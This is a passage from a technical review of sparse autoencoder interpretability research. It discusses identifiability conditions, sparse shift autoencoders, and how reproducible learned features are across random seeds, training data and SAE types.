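The other requirement is sufficient diversity. For every set of *k* atoms that occur together, the coefficients must spread over a region with positive *k*-dimensional volume. This rules out coefficients in a fixed ratio but allows ratios that vary within a limited range, such as 1:2 to 2:1.

If 40 of 4,096 atoms were active at random on each input, about 27% of pairs of inputs would share exactly one atom, so richness would hold easily. But real features don't activate at random. A single feature that is active on every input violates richness for all the others, because any two inputs share it and so can't share only some other atom. A strict hierarchy also violates richness, because two inputs that share "penguin" always share "bird" as well.

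The condition applies to the codes of the trained SAE, so a researcher can look for violations by counting how often the SAE's features occur together. But these counts can't confirm the condition for the network's own features, because the SAE may already have blended concepts that rarely occur apart.

Peng and colleagues' Theorem 2, which guarantees the recovery of the most common true atoms, uses a stricter condition called regularity. For every pair of atoms *i* and *j*, *j* must be inactive with probability at least ρ when *i* is active. For every set of atoms that occurs together, the probability density must also lie between two positive limits at every combination of strengths between 0 and 1. A dataset in which the strengths of two co-occurring atoms only have ratios between 1:2 and 2:1 would therefore fail.

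In the example where each concept occurs alone on 1% of inputs, ρ can be at most about 0.01. The constant *C* in the theorem's guarantee may depend on ρ, so the guarantee could be very weak for features that rarely occur apart.

### Several datasets and interventions

The results for SAEs assume a linear decoder. If an unknown nonlinear function mixes the concepts, independent samples from one distribution are generally not enough to identify them. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) explains that the problem is harder when the concepts influence one another. In that case, one could replace the concepts with the independent sources of randomness behind them, adjust the mixing function to compensate, and generate exactly the same data.

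Several datasets can help if the learner knows which dataset each example came from. For example, two independent Gaussian concepts with equal variance form a round cloud, and a single dataset can't reveal the original axes. If a second dataset has the same mixing but twice the variance in "French", its cloud is stretched along the French direction, and comparing the two datasets reveals both axes. If the variance of both concepts doubled, the second cloud would also be round and the extra data would not help. The variances of the concepts must therefore change by different factors between datasets.

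Researchers in nonlinear ICA call this requirement sufficient variability. They usually assume that an auxiliary variable, such as a dataset label or the time, is observed and that the concepts are independent given its value. The concepts' distributions must then change with this variable in enough different ways. For *n* concepts, a standard version of the condition requires a matrix with one row per dataset and 2*n* columns to have rank 2*n*. According to Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, this takes 2*n* + 1 datasets.

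Rajendran and colleagues need fewer datasets because they aim to recover only *n* chosen concepts, not everything that generated the data. They start with a base dataset and form others by filtering it, with some noise, for examples in which certain concepts have certain values. Two conditions must hold:

- For any two concepts, some dataset fixes the first but not the second.
- The datasets fix the concepts in sufficiently different combinations and at sufficiently different values. (Formally, the matrix showing which dataset fixes which concept has rank *n*, and some weighted sum of its rows is zero while the same weighted sum of the fixed values is nonzero for every concept.)

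For French and legal text, a base dataset and three filtered ones are enough. The first filtered dataset could fix French at strength 1, the second legal text at strength 1, and the third both at strength 2. If the third fixed both at strength 1, the second condition would fail, because each concept would appear at only one fixed value. Learning the concepts doesn't require labels for which ones each dataset fixes. For *n* concepts, *n* + 2 datasets are usually enough to recover each one up to order, scale and a constant shift. For 5 concepts in a model with 1,000 underlying dimensions, that means 7 datasets, whereas recovering every dimension would typically take about 1,000.

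Rajendran and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with two to four concepts. They trained a neural network to distinguish each filtered dataset from the base dataset, then measured the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs learned and true variables one to one and averages their absolute correlations. A perfect score is 1, and their scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. For language models, they assume that the training data are diverse enough for the theory to apply. Their experiment with LLaMA used labelled examples of a single concept, truthfulness, so it doesn't test whether several concepts can be separated.

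An intervention can create variation that ordinary data lack. If legal text tends to be formal, for example, a perfect intervention on formality would set it regardless of whether the text is legal, breaking the dependence between the two. For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the original dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to identify both, apart from finely tuned exceptions. For any number of variables, they prove identifiability with two different perfect interventions on each. Both results apply to the causal graph as well as the variables.

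Contexts that change several factors at once can also be useful. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) studies data with an observed action, context or time order that directly affects only a few factors. The method looks for the sparsest set of influences that explains the data. If every context that changes one factor also changes another, sparsity gives no reason to separate the two. The theory describes which factors may remain mixed. It also assumes that factors do not influence one another at the same moment, which would exclude a case such as "penguin" always implying "bird".

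The table compares these requirements. "Labelled" means that the learner knows which dataset or context each example came from, not that anyone has named the concepts.

| Result | Data | What must vary | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, Theorem 3.6 | One unlabelled distribution | Combinations of active atoms and their strengths | Nearly the same dictionary and codes in each run |
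| Peng and colleagues, Theorem 2 | One unlabelled distribution | Every pair of atoms must occur apart often enough, at all strengths | The most common true atoms |
| Nonlinear ICA | 2*n* + 1 labelled datasets | The distributions of the factors | Every factor |
| Rajendran and colleagues | Usually *n* + 2 labelled datasets | Which concepts each dataset fixes, and at what values | The *n* chosen concepts |
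| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Two labelled datasets per variable | One variable at a time | Every variable and the causal graph |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | Examples labelled by context, action or time | A few factors at a time | Every factor, or groups that remain mixed |

The theorems for nonlinear mixing assume that no two settings of the underlying variables give the same observation. If the observations are activation vectors, this generally excludes superposition, because the variables can't outnumber the dimensions. Standard SAE training also pools text from many sources and discards the source labels. SAEs trained this way can benefit from the variation between sources, but these theorems don't apply to them.

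### Sparse shift autoencoders

Pairs of inputs are a compromise between one unlabelled distribution and several labelled ones. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on the difference between two activation vectors instead of on the vectors themselves. If concepts combine linearly, any concept with the same strength in both inputs cancels out. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" share a shape and an object, so only appearance, colour and texture remain in the difference.

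A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) has a linear encoder and decoder. It minimises reconstruction error subject to a limit on the average number of nonzero entries in its code. (In practice, the limit applies to the L1 norm.) The identifiability theorem assumes that:

- concepts are linear in the activations;
- the concepts that change across the dataset have linearly independent directions, so there are at most as many of them as dimensions;
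- for any two of these concepts, some pairs of inputs change the first but not the second;
- the sizes of the changes vary continuously, without fixed ratios.

If the code has one entry for each changing concept and the limit equals the true average number of changes, the SSAE recovers each change up to order and scale. The proof shows that a perfect reconstruction can differ from the true changes only by an invertible linear map, and that any map that mixes concepts would push the average number of nonzero entries above the limit. Suppose half the pairs change only sentiment and half change only topic. The correct code has one nonzero entry per pair, while a code for the sum and difference of the two changes has two. The theorem still holds if every pair changes all the concepts but one, as long as each concept is sometimes the one that stays the same.

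If sentiment and topic always change together, both codes have two nonzero entries per pair, so sparsity can't tell the codes apart. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give this as a case where the learned quantities will represent neither sentiment nor topic separately. A classifier based on such a feature could work well until it is applied to data in which sentiment and topic vary separately. Joshi and colleagues similarly interpret reported failures of SAE-based classifiers on new data as a sign that the training data did not determine which features should generalise.

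Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested SSAEs on last-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Some of their datasets consisted of about 100 to 200 word pairs, such as a masculine noun and its feminine counterpart, or an English word and its French translation. They also used existing datasets on topics such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The table gives the mean correlation coefficient for three datasets. The linear probe is a classifier trained with concept labels, which the other methods don't use.

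| Dataset | Model | SSAE | Public SAE | TopK SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and language | Gemma-2-2B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gender and language | Pythia-70M | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Two correlated language changes | Gemma-2-2B | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Two correlated language changes | Pythia-70M | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Sycophancy | Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
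| Sycophancy | Pythia-70M | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

Among the methods without concept labels, the SSAE had the highest average score on all eight datasets for Gemma and on seven of eight for Pythia, though many of the margins were small. Its clearest advantage was on correlated changes (English to French and English to German), where an SSAE should help according to the theory, but this advantage over the public SAE almost disappeared in Pythia. In another test, the SSAE's vector for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, while the vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

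These results are encouraging for small sets of concepts, but they don't show that an SSAE can recover the thousands of concepts in general text. The word-pair datasets had at most two changing concepts, and those with only one couldn't test whether an SSAE separates concepts. Joshi and colleagues also used codes as large as the activation vectors, whereas the theorem requires one entry per changing concept. When they increased the code size beyond the number of changing concepts in a separate test, the mean correlation coefficient fell substantially, although steering became more accurate.

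One suggestion is to form pairs by sampling any two texts from an existing dataset. This is easy, but it weakens the guarantee. In a broad dataset, almost any concept can differ between two random texts, so the number of changing concepts may exceed the number of dimensions. The differences may also be less sparse than the original codes, because two inputs with *k* active concepts each can differ in up to 2*k* of them. The method is therefore better supported for pairs that share most of their content.

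### SAEs trained on different data

The data an SAE is trained on can determine which features the SAE separates. The loan-word feature that Dorrell found in GPT-2 Small is probably an example. The SAE's training data contained little French, so the SAE had few chances to distinguish French loan words from French in general.

Peng and colleagues tested how far features depend on the training data. Their recovery principle predicts that SAEs trained on different datasets should share the features that are common in both. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features and *k* = 64 on embeddings from the Gemini and Nemotron models, using five selections of text:

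- the full collection of 13 datasets;
- the datasets built from Wikipedia;
- the datasets not built from Wikipedia;
- two groups formed by dividing datasets at random.

The last four selections left out a multilingual dataset that was part of the full collection.

Between 26% and 59% of atoms had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, depending on the pair of SAEs. Counting only unambiguous matches gave 25% to 57%. Comparing features by their activity across texts, rather than by their atoms, gave 22% to 61%. Features that were common in both datasets were more likely to match, as the theory predicts.

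This is good evidence that many features don't depend on one particular dataset. However, the range of 26% to 59% covers both separate and overlapping training data. The Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia selections share no datasets, and neither do the two random groups, but the full collection includes text from all four.

The figures also don't show how much of the mismatch comes from the data. SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds can differ too, so a researcher would need to compare these percentages with the agreement between seeds on the same dataset. The amount of training data could also matter, since a larger sample is more likely to include rare examples of one concept without the other.

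As a baseline, Peng and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the same selections. At most 15% of the components matched, and the median was 1%. They take this as a sign that similarity between the datasets does not fully explain the agreement between SAEs. But principal components are a poor measure of how similar two datasets are. When two components have nearly equal variance, a slight change in the data can rotate them freely within the plane they span, so few may match even if the datasets are very similar. The comparison shows that SAE features are more stable than principal components, but it doesn't rule out shared statistics as the reason the SAEs agree.

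Two SAEs could learn the same feature because their training datasets share a correlation, even if the network doesn't represent that feature as a unit. If penguins and Antarctica usually appear together in both Wikipedia and other text, SAEs trained on either could learn one feature for the combination, even if the network represents the two concepts separately. To test this explanation, a researcher could train another SAE on text in which penguins and Antarctica often appear apart and check whether the combined feature disappears.

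A feature may also recur because certain texts are easy to group in almost any representation. Peng and colleagues compared their largest SAEs for Gemini and Nemotron, each with 131,072 features, and found about 11,000 pairs of features whose activity across texts correlated at 0.7 or higher. Examples include features for mechanical bearings and for trade tariffs. The researchers suggest that different models may share a set of atomic features. But texts about tariffs have a distinctive vocabulary, so a feature for tariffs could also arise from a much simpler representation, such as word counts.

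Training SAEs on word counts, or on an untrained copy of the network, would help separate these explanations. If a feature recurs across datasets in the trained network but appears in neither control, it is more likely to reflect something the network has learned.

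## How many features return when training is repeated

To measure how much SAEs differ by chance, researchers train several on the same activations and change only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. In published results, the share of features that return ranges from under 2% to more than 90%. Researchers measure this share in different ways, and it also depends heavily on how they train the SAE.

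### Repeated runs on the same activations

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. Under their strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder to agree on each match, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The matched pairs formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated features.

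They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia activations. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of returning in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The chance of returning must therefore differ greatly between features.

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this chance for individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and *k* = 64. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average feature returned in about 75% of the runs. They call a feature stable if it returns in at least 95% of runs, and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. By these definitions, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable,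 which leaves 38% in between. (Elsewhere they report 45% and 8% for the same settings, so these shares are uncertain by several percentage points.)

Song and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between matched atoms. For TopK SAEs, it was 0.82 across three runs on Pythia-160M and 0.79 across two runs on Gemma-2-2B. They tried several sparsity settings for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest average, so these are best-case figures.

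Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of three values of *k*, using layer 3 of Pythia-70M and a billion tokens. They count a feature as stable if it has a match in both of the other runs. The stable share was 64% at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. At *k* = 64, the shares were similar in Pythia-160M (67%), Pythia-410M (56%) and GPT-2 Small (57%).

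Lim and colleagues also checked whether matched features are active on the same tokens. At *k* = 64 and *k* = 128, the median correlation between the activations of a stable feature and its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-closest atom. Most matches in these SAEs therefore seem genuine.

The same layer of Pythia-70M can give a very different result. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) compared three runs of an ordinary TopK SAE with 16,384 features, with *k* ranging from 40 to 320. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the runs shared less than 2% of their features.

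### Repeated runs with less data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. As the training data increased, the strictly shared fraction rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for BatchTopK SAEs, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

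With 25 million training vectors, reconstruction was already close to that of the full-data SAE. Automatically generated labels did not improve consistently with more data, and some SAEs trained on less data scored higher. A researcher who looked only at these two measures could conclude that training was long enough even though most features were still changing. With 5 million vectors, the encoder and decoder already agreed on a counterpart for 67% of the BatchTopK features, but few of those counterparts were close.

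Two details limit what this experiment shows about repeated training. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same position in both SAEs. With thousands of possible positions, this is unlikely to be chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same initial weights. Different seeds might have given lower agreement. Also, according to the paper, the number of training steps was fixed, yet each selected vector was used only once. With a fixed batch size, these can't both be true when the amount of data varies, so the results may not separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

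The table gives the main results for ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. "Strict" refers to Paulo and Belrose's matching rule.

| Study | Model | Features | *k* | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | – | 2 seeds | 30% shared (strict) |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 33,000 | – | 2 seeds | 42% shared (strict) |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | 20 | 3 seeds | Average cosine 0.82 |
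| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 80 | 2 seeds | Average cosine 0.79 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 64 | 96 seeds | Average return rate 75%; 52% return in at least 95% of runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64, 128, 256 | 3 seeds | 64%, 56%, 3% return in both other runs |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | 40 to 320 | 3 seeds | Under 2% shared (strict) |
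| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 80 or 160 | 50 million vectors against 500 million | 29% shared (strict) |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the figures are average similarities, and others are shares of features above a threshold. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with *k* = 64, the average cosine between a feature and its best match was 0.79, but only 64% of features were stable. Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs from one comparison by similarity, and about 83% had a cosine above 0.58, so the share above 0.7 must be lower. Their average of 0.82 is therefore compatible with the shares that Lim and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues report.

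The measured stability also depends on how many runs a feature must return in. Across Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 SAEs, the average feature has a match in 75% of other runs, but only 52% of features return nearly every time. A feature that returns in 80% of runs would fail their test for stability, but it would have a 64% chance of passing Lim and colleagues' test, which involves only two other runs.

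Requiring the encoder to match as well as the decoder can make the share of features that return much lower. In one setup, Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that 48% of features had a match by decoder alone, but only 1.7% did when the encoder also had to match. The effect is probably smaller in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, where encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated. Matching each feature to its nearest atom instead of pairing features one to one made little difference in their data.

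However, different matching rules can't explain the gap between the two results for Pythia-70M. Jedryszek and Crook report an average cosine of at most 0.32 between each feature and its best match, compared with 0.79 for Lim and colleagues. Two random dictionaries of the size Jedryszek and Crook used would score about 0.18. Their SAEs must have been much less alike than those of Lim and colleagues, even though the model and layer were the same.

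Training length may partly explain how many features return. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increases agreement between runs. But longer training doesn't seem to make every feature return. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

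Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all found that a higher *k* reduces agreement in TopK SAEs. In GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62% at *k* = 32 to 50% at *k* = 80. In Pythia-70M, it fell to 3% at *k* = 256, partly because 69% of the dictionary's features were dead, meaning never active. But even among features that were active at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens, only about 16% were stable. In Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, 256 is also the largest *k* for which sparse codes can be unique without further restrictions, so it is not surprising that sparsity did little to determine the dictionary.

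The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs on Pythia-160M share a smaller fraction of their features. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Most of these experiments also hold fixed something that a full repetition would change. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes their SAEs easier to match. Sharing the initial weights could have a similar effect. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection, so those SAEs may agree more than independently trained ones would.

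### TopK or ReLU

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty share more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite, with an average cosine of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 and 0.57 on Gemma-2-2B.

Dead features probably explain much of this conflict. Song and colleagues' average covers the whole dictionary, and their ReLU SAEs had many more dead or nearly dead features than their TopK SAEs. Such features receive little training, so training does little to make their atoms match between runs. If 40% of features were dead and had an average cosine of 0.1 with their matches, while the others averaged 0.75, the overall average would be 0.49, close to the reported 0.47. The 40%, 0.1 and 0.75 are only illustrative, because Song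 and colleagues don't give a separate average for active features.

Their choice of settings may also have put ReLU at a disadvantage. On Pythia-160M, the best ReLU result came from the largest L1 penalty they tried, so a still larger one might have done better. (The best TopK result similarly came from the smallest *k*.)

Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 is more informative because it includes reconstruction quality. Their training also used a loss term that helps dead features become active again. In the table, "variance explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

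| SAE type | Active features per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAE is more stable whether the two SAEs are roughly matched on the number of active features or on reconstruction quality. In the first case (62 and 64 active features), it reconstructs the activations less well, and in the second (85.6% and 86.2% reconstruction quality), it needs almost three times as many active features. Ghosh and colleagues also found higher agreement for ReLU at every amount of data they tested, although their ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs may have differed in size.

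On balance, ReLU with an L1 penalty seems to give more reproducible features than TopK if training doesn't leave much of the dictionary dead, though its reconstruction or sparsity is somewhat worse. The evidence is strongest for GPT-2. To settle the question for Pythia and Gemma, someone would need to repeat Song and colleagues' comparison on active features alone.

This doesn't make the ReLU features more accurate. The L1 penalty encourages absorption, and the same absorbed feature could return in every run. Similarly, a low *k* makes TopK features more stable but can also produce blends. Song and colleagues suggest using agreement between runs to choose *k*. For Gemma-2-2B, agreement was highest at *k* = 80, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence on the same model pointed to roughly 200. Tuning an SAE for stability alone might therefore produce blends that are highly reproducible.

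### Which features return

Features that are active more often are more likely to return. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the average cosine rose steadily with frequency:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

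Gerasimov and colleagues found the same tendency. Their stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and their unstable ones on 0.18%.

Frequency nevertheless poorly predicts whether a particular feature will return. Lim and colleagues tested how well it ranks stable features above unstable ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it scored only 0.61. The closeness of a feature's atom to its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary scored 0.82. Frequency may have scored low partly because they excluded features with fewer than 100 activations in their sample, or about 76 per million tokens. In Song and colleagues' data, much of the increase in similarity with frequency occurs below that level. Paulo and Belrose also found that many features without a counterpart were active more often than features that returned in every run.

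Stable features also tend to have broader meanings. Gerasimov and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-32B to write a label for each feature. Among the labels that best predicted when their features would be active, "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of those for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "wr", while a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. After being shown 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy, using only their labels.

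These differences are large, but frequency may explain part of them, since words that begin with a particular pair of letters can be rare. Many stable features are also simple, and some respond to a single word.

Features that match closely usually have similar labels. Song and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the labels of matched features were. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.7 for the least similar pairs. The trend is clear, although each group had only 20 pairs.

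### What happens when stable or unstable features are removed

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group contributes by masking features, which means setting their coefficients to zero before the SAE reconstructs the activation vector. They first measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Then they put the reconstruction into GPT-2 in place of the original vector and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

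Stable features are active more often, so masking equal numbers from each group would have been unfair. The test therefore masked 4*N* unstable features for every *N* stable ones, with both sets chosen at random, and was repeated ten times. At the average frequencies above, four unstable features are active on about 0.72% of tokens in total, against 0.44% for one stable feature. The larger number of unstable features should more than make up for the difference in frequency, although unstable features are also less likely to have very high activations.

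Masking the unstable features made reconstruction only slightly worse and had a modest effect on next-token prediction. Masking a quarter as many stable features worsened both far more. The difference in reconstruction makes sense because an SAE is trained to reduce reconstruction error, which strongly favors atoms that remove a lot of error but barely favors one minor atom over another. The effect on next-token prediction is stronger evidence that stable features carry information GPT-2 uses, since the SAE was not trained to improve those predictions.

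The test measures average effects, so it can't rule out that an unstable feature is important on the few inputs where it is active. For instance, a feature for a rare but dangerous request could have almost no effect on average loss. The test also removes features in groups, so it doesn't show what any one of them does.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Networks with random weights also provide a control for measures of SAE quality. If an SAE trained on such a network scores as well as one trained on a real language model, the measure can't show that the SAE has found learned features.

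In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to automatically generated labels. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with randomised weights. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised the rest. They also used Pythia's own weights from before training.

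For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a language model label each one, then use the label to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. In smaller models, the trained network had a clearer advantage. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same word recurred, and scores fell nearly to chance. The labelling test can therefore detect a lack of structure, but it can't reliably distinguish structure the network has learned from structure already present in the text.

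The features themselves did differ. Most features in the randomised networks responded to one or a few specific tokens, and this didn't change much from early to late layers. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. Labels for single-token features are easy to write and check, which may be why they score so well.

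Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, with the same SAE settings. Labels could again score highly, but few features were stable and most were unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. In the trained GPT-2, a large share of features was stable across the same range.

This is good evidence that the stable features in GPT-2 depend on what the network has learned. Both networks processed text, so if the statistics of the text were enough to make features return, many should also have returned in the random network. But a random network may scramble patterns that are easy to find in the text, which the word-count control suggested earlier would keep intact. The comparison also concerns whole dictionaries in a single model, so it shows that training GPT-2 makes many more features reproducible, but not which stable features GPT-2 learned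 and which come from simple properties of the text.

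## Why some features do not return, and what makes them more reproducible

A feature may fail to return because it is noise, a direction that one run happened to use and that reflects nothing lasting in the activations. Training may also have stopped at a different poor solution in each run. The SAE's one-layer encoder may be too simple to compute the right codes, so training produces atoms whose codes it can compute instead. Or the activations may fill a subspace that many sets of atoms describe equally well, and each run learns one of them.

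These explanations make different predictions. If unstable features are noise, they should have little in common across runs. If optimisation is the problem, the runs with the lowest loss should have the most similar features. If the encoder is the problem, a better method of finding codes should make the features more similar across runs. If many sets of atoms can span the same subspace, the atoms should differ between runs while the subspace stays the same. Several of these causes could affect the same SAE.

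### One plane, two sets of atoms

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight at 0 degrees and noon at 180, in a plane that it uses for nothing else. One SAE learns three atoms in this plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, which a researcher labels "midnight", "8 am" and "4 pm". A second SAE, trained with a different seed, learns atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, which the researcher labels "4 am", "noon" and "8 pm".

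With atoms spaced this way, every point in the plane has exactly one non-negative code that uses at most two atoms, so both SAEs reconstruct every time of day perfectly with *k* = 2. If all times are equally common, the average L1 penalty is also the same, because one dictionary is a rotation of the other. But even the closest atoms across the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so no feature counts as returning.

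Uneven data could settle which labels are right, but more data of the same kind or a better encoder would not. If most inputs were about midnight, 8 am or 4 pm, the first SAE would need one atom to represent each of these inputs, with an L1 penalty of 1, and the second would need two, with a penalty of 2.

Seed comparisons can also miss this kind of ambiguity. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so if the second dictionary were a random rotation of the first, its atoms would count as matches about three quarters of the time.

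### The subspace of unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 SAEs for GPT-2. They first measured the effective rank of the stable and unstable atoms, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of atoms fills. If *s*₁, *s*₂, … are the singular values of the matrix of atoms and *pᵢ* is *sᵢ* divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

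The effective rank of a set of atoms is *r* when they are spread evenly over *r* perpendicular directions. In sets of equal size, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 500 (0.65 × 768), and the stable ones about 620.

They then took the directions that best cover the unstable atoms of one run and measured how well they cover the unstable atoms of another. They did almost as well as the other run's own best directions. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one run worked about equally well on another. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7, whereas labelling every atom unstable would score roughly 0.2.

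Unstable atoms therefore don't point in completely random directions. But 500 dimensions is a large part of a 768-dimensional space, and the activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Atoms fitted to accidental details of the data would also tend to lie in the directions of high variance, which are the same in every run. A useful control would be to repeat the comparison with atoms made from randomly chosen activation vectors.

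Another of their experiments gives a stronger reason to doubt that unstable features are only noise. They built an SAE from atoms that return fairly often and trained it briefly. Some of its features then moved to directions that return less often, which suggests these directions help reconstruct the activations.

Gerasimov and colleagues also created synthetic data with an ambiguous subspace. In the main version, 80 true atoms point in random directions in 32 dimensions, and another 20 lie in a single plane. Each input is the sum of eight atoms, each at strength 1. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 ordinary atoms almost perfectly, but the features matched to the other 20 returned only about 25% of the time. Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary fails the spark condition.

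But rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 25%. If another run had even 10 atoms at random angles in the plane, an atom in that plane would have a match above 0.7 among them about 95% of the time. So the SAEs must have kept very few atoms in the plane or learned atoms that point partly out of it.

The synthetic data also contained information about the true atoms that the SAEs didn't use. If the eight atoms are drawn at random, about a third of inputs include exactly one of the 20 atoms in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which exactly one unstable feature was active, subtracted the contribution of the stable features, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true atoms than the SAE's atoms were. But when they fixed these centres in the dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve.

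This model shows that an ambiguous subspace is enough to produce unstable features. As Gerasimov and colleagues note, it doesn't show that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way. Low agreement between seeds isn't evidence for this explanation either. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between seeds in SAEs for Gemma 3 and Llama models. It attributes this to the many equivalent sparse decompositions that a large dictionary allows, but poor or short training could produce equally low figures.

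### Concepts with several dimensions

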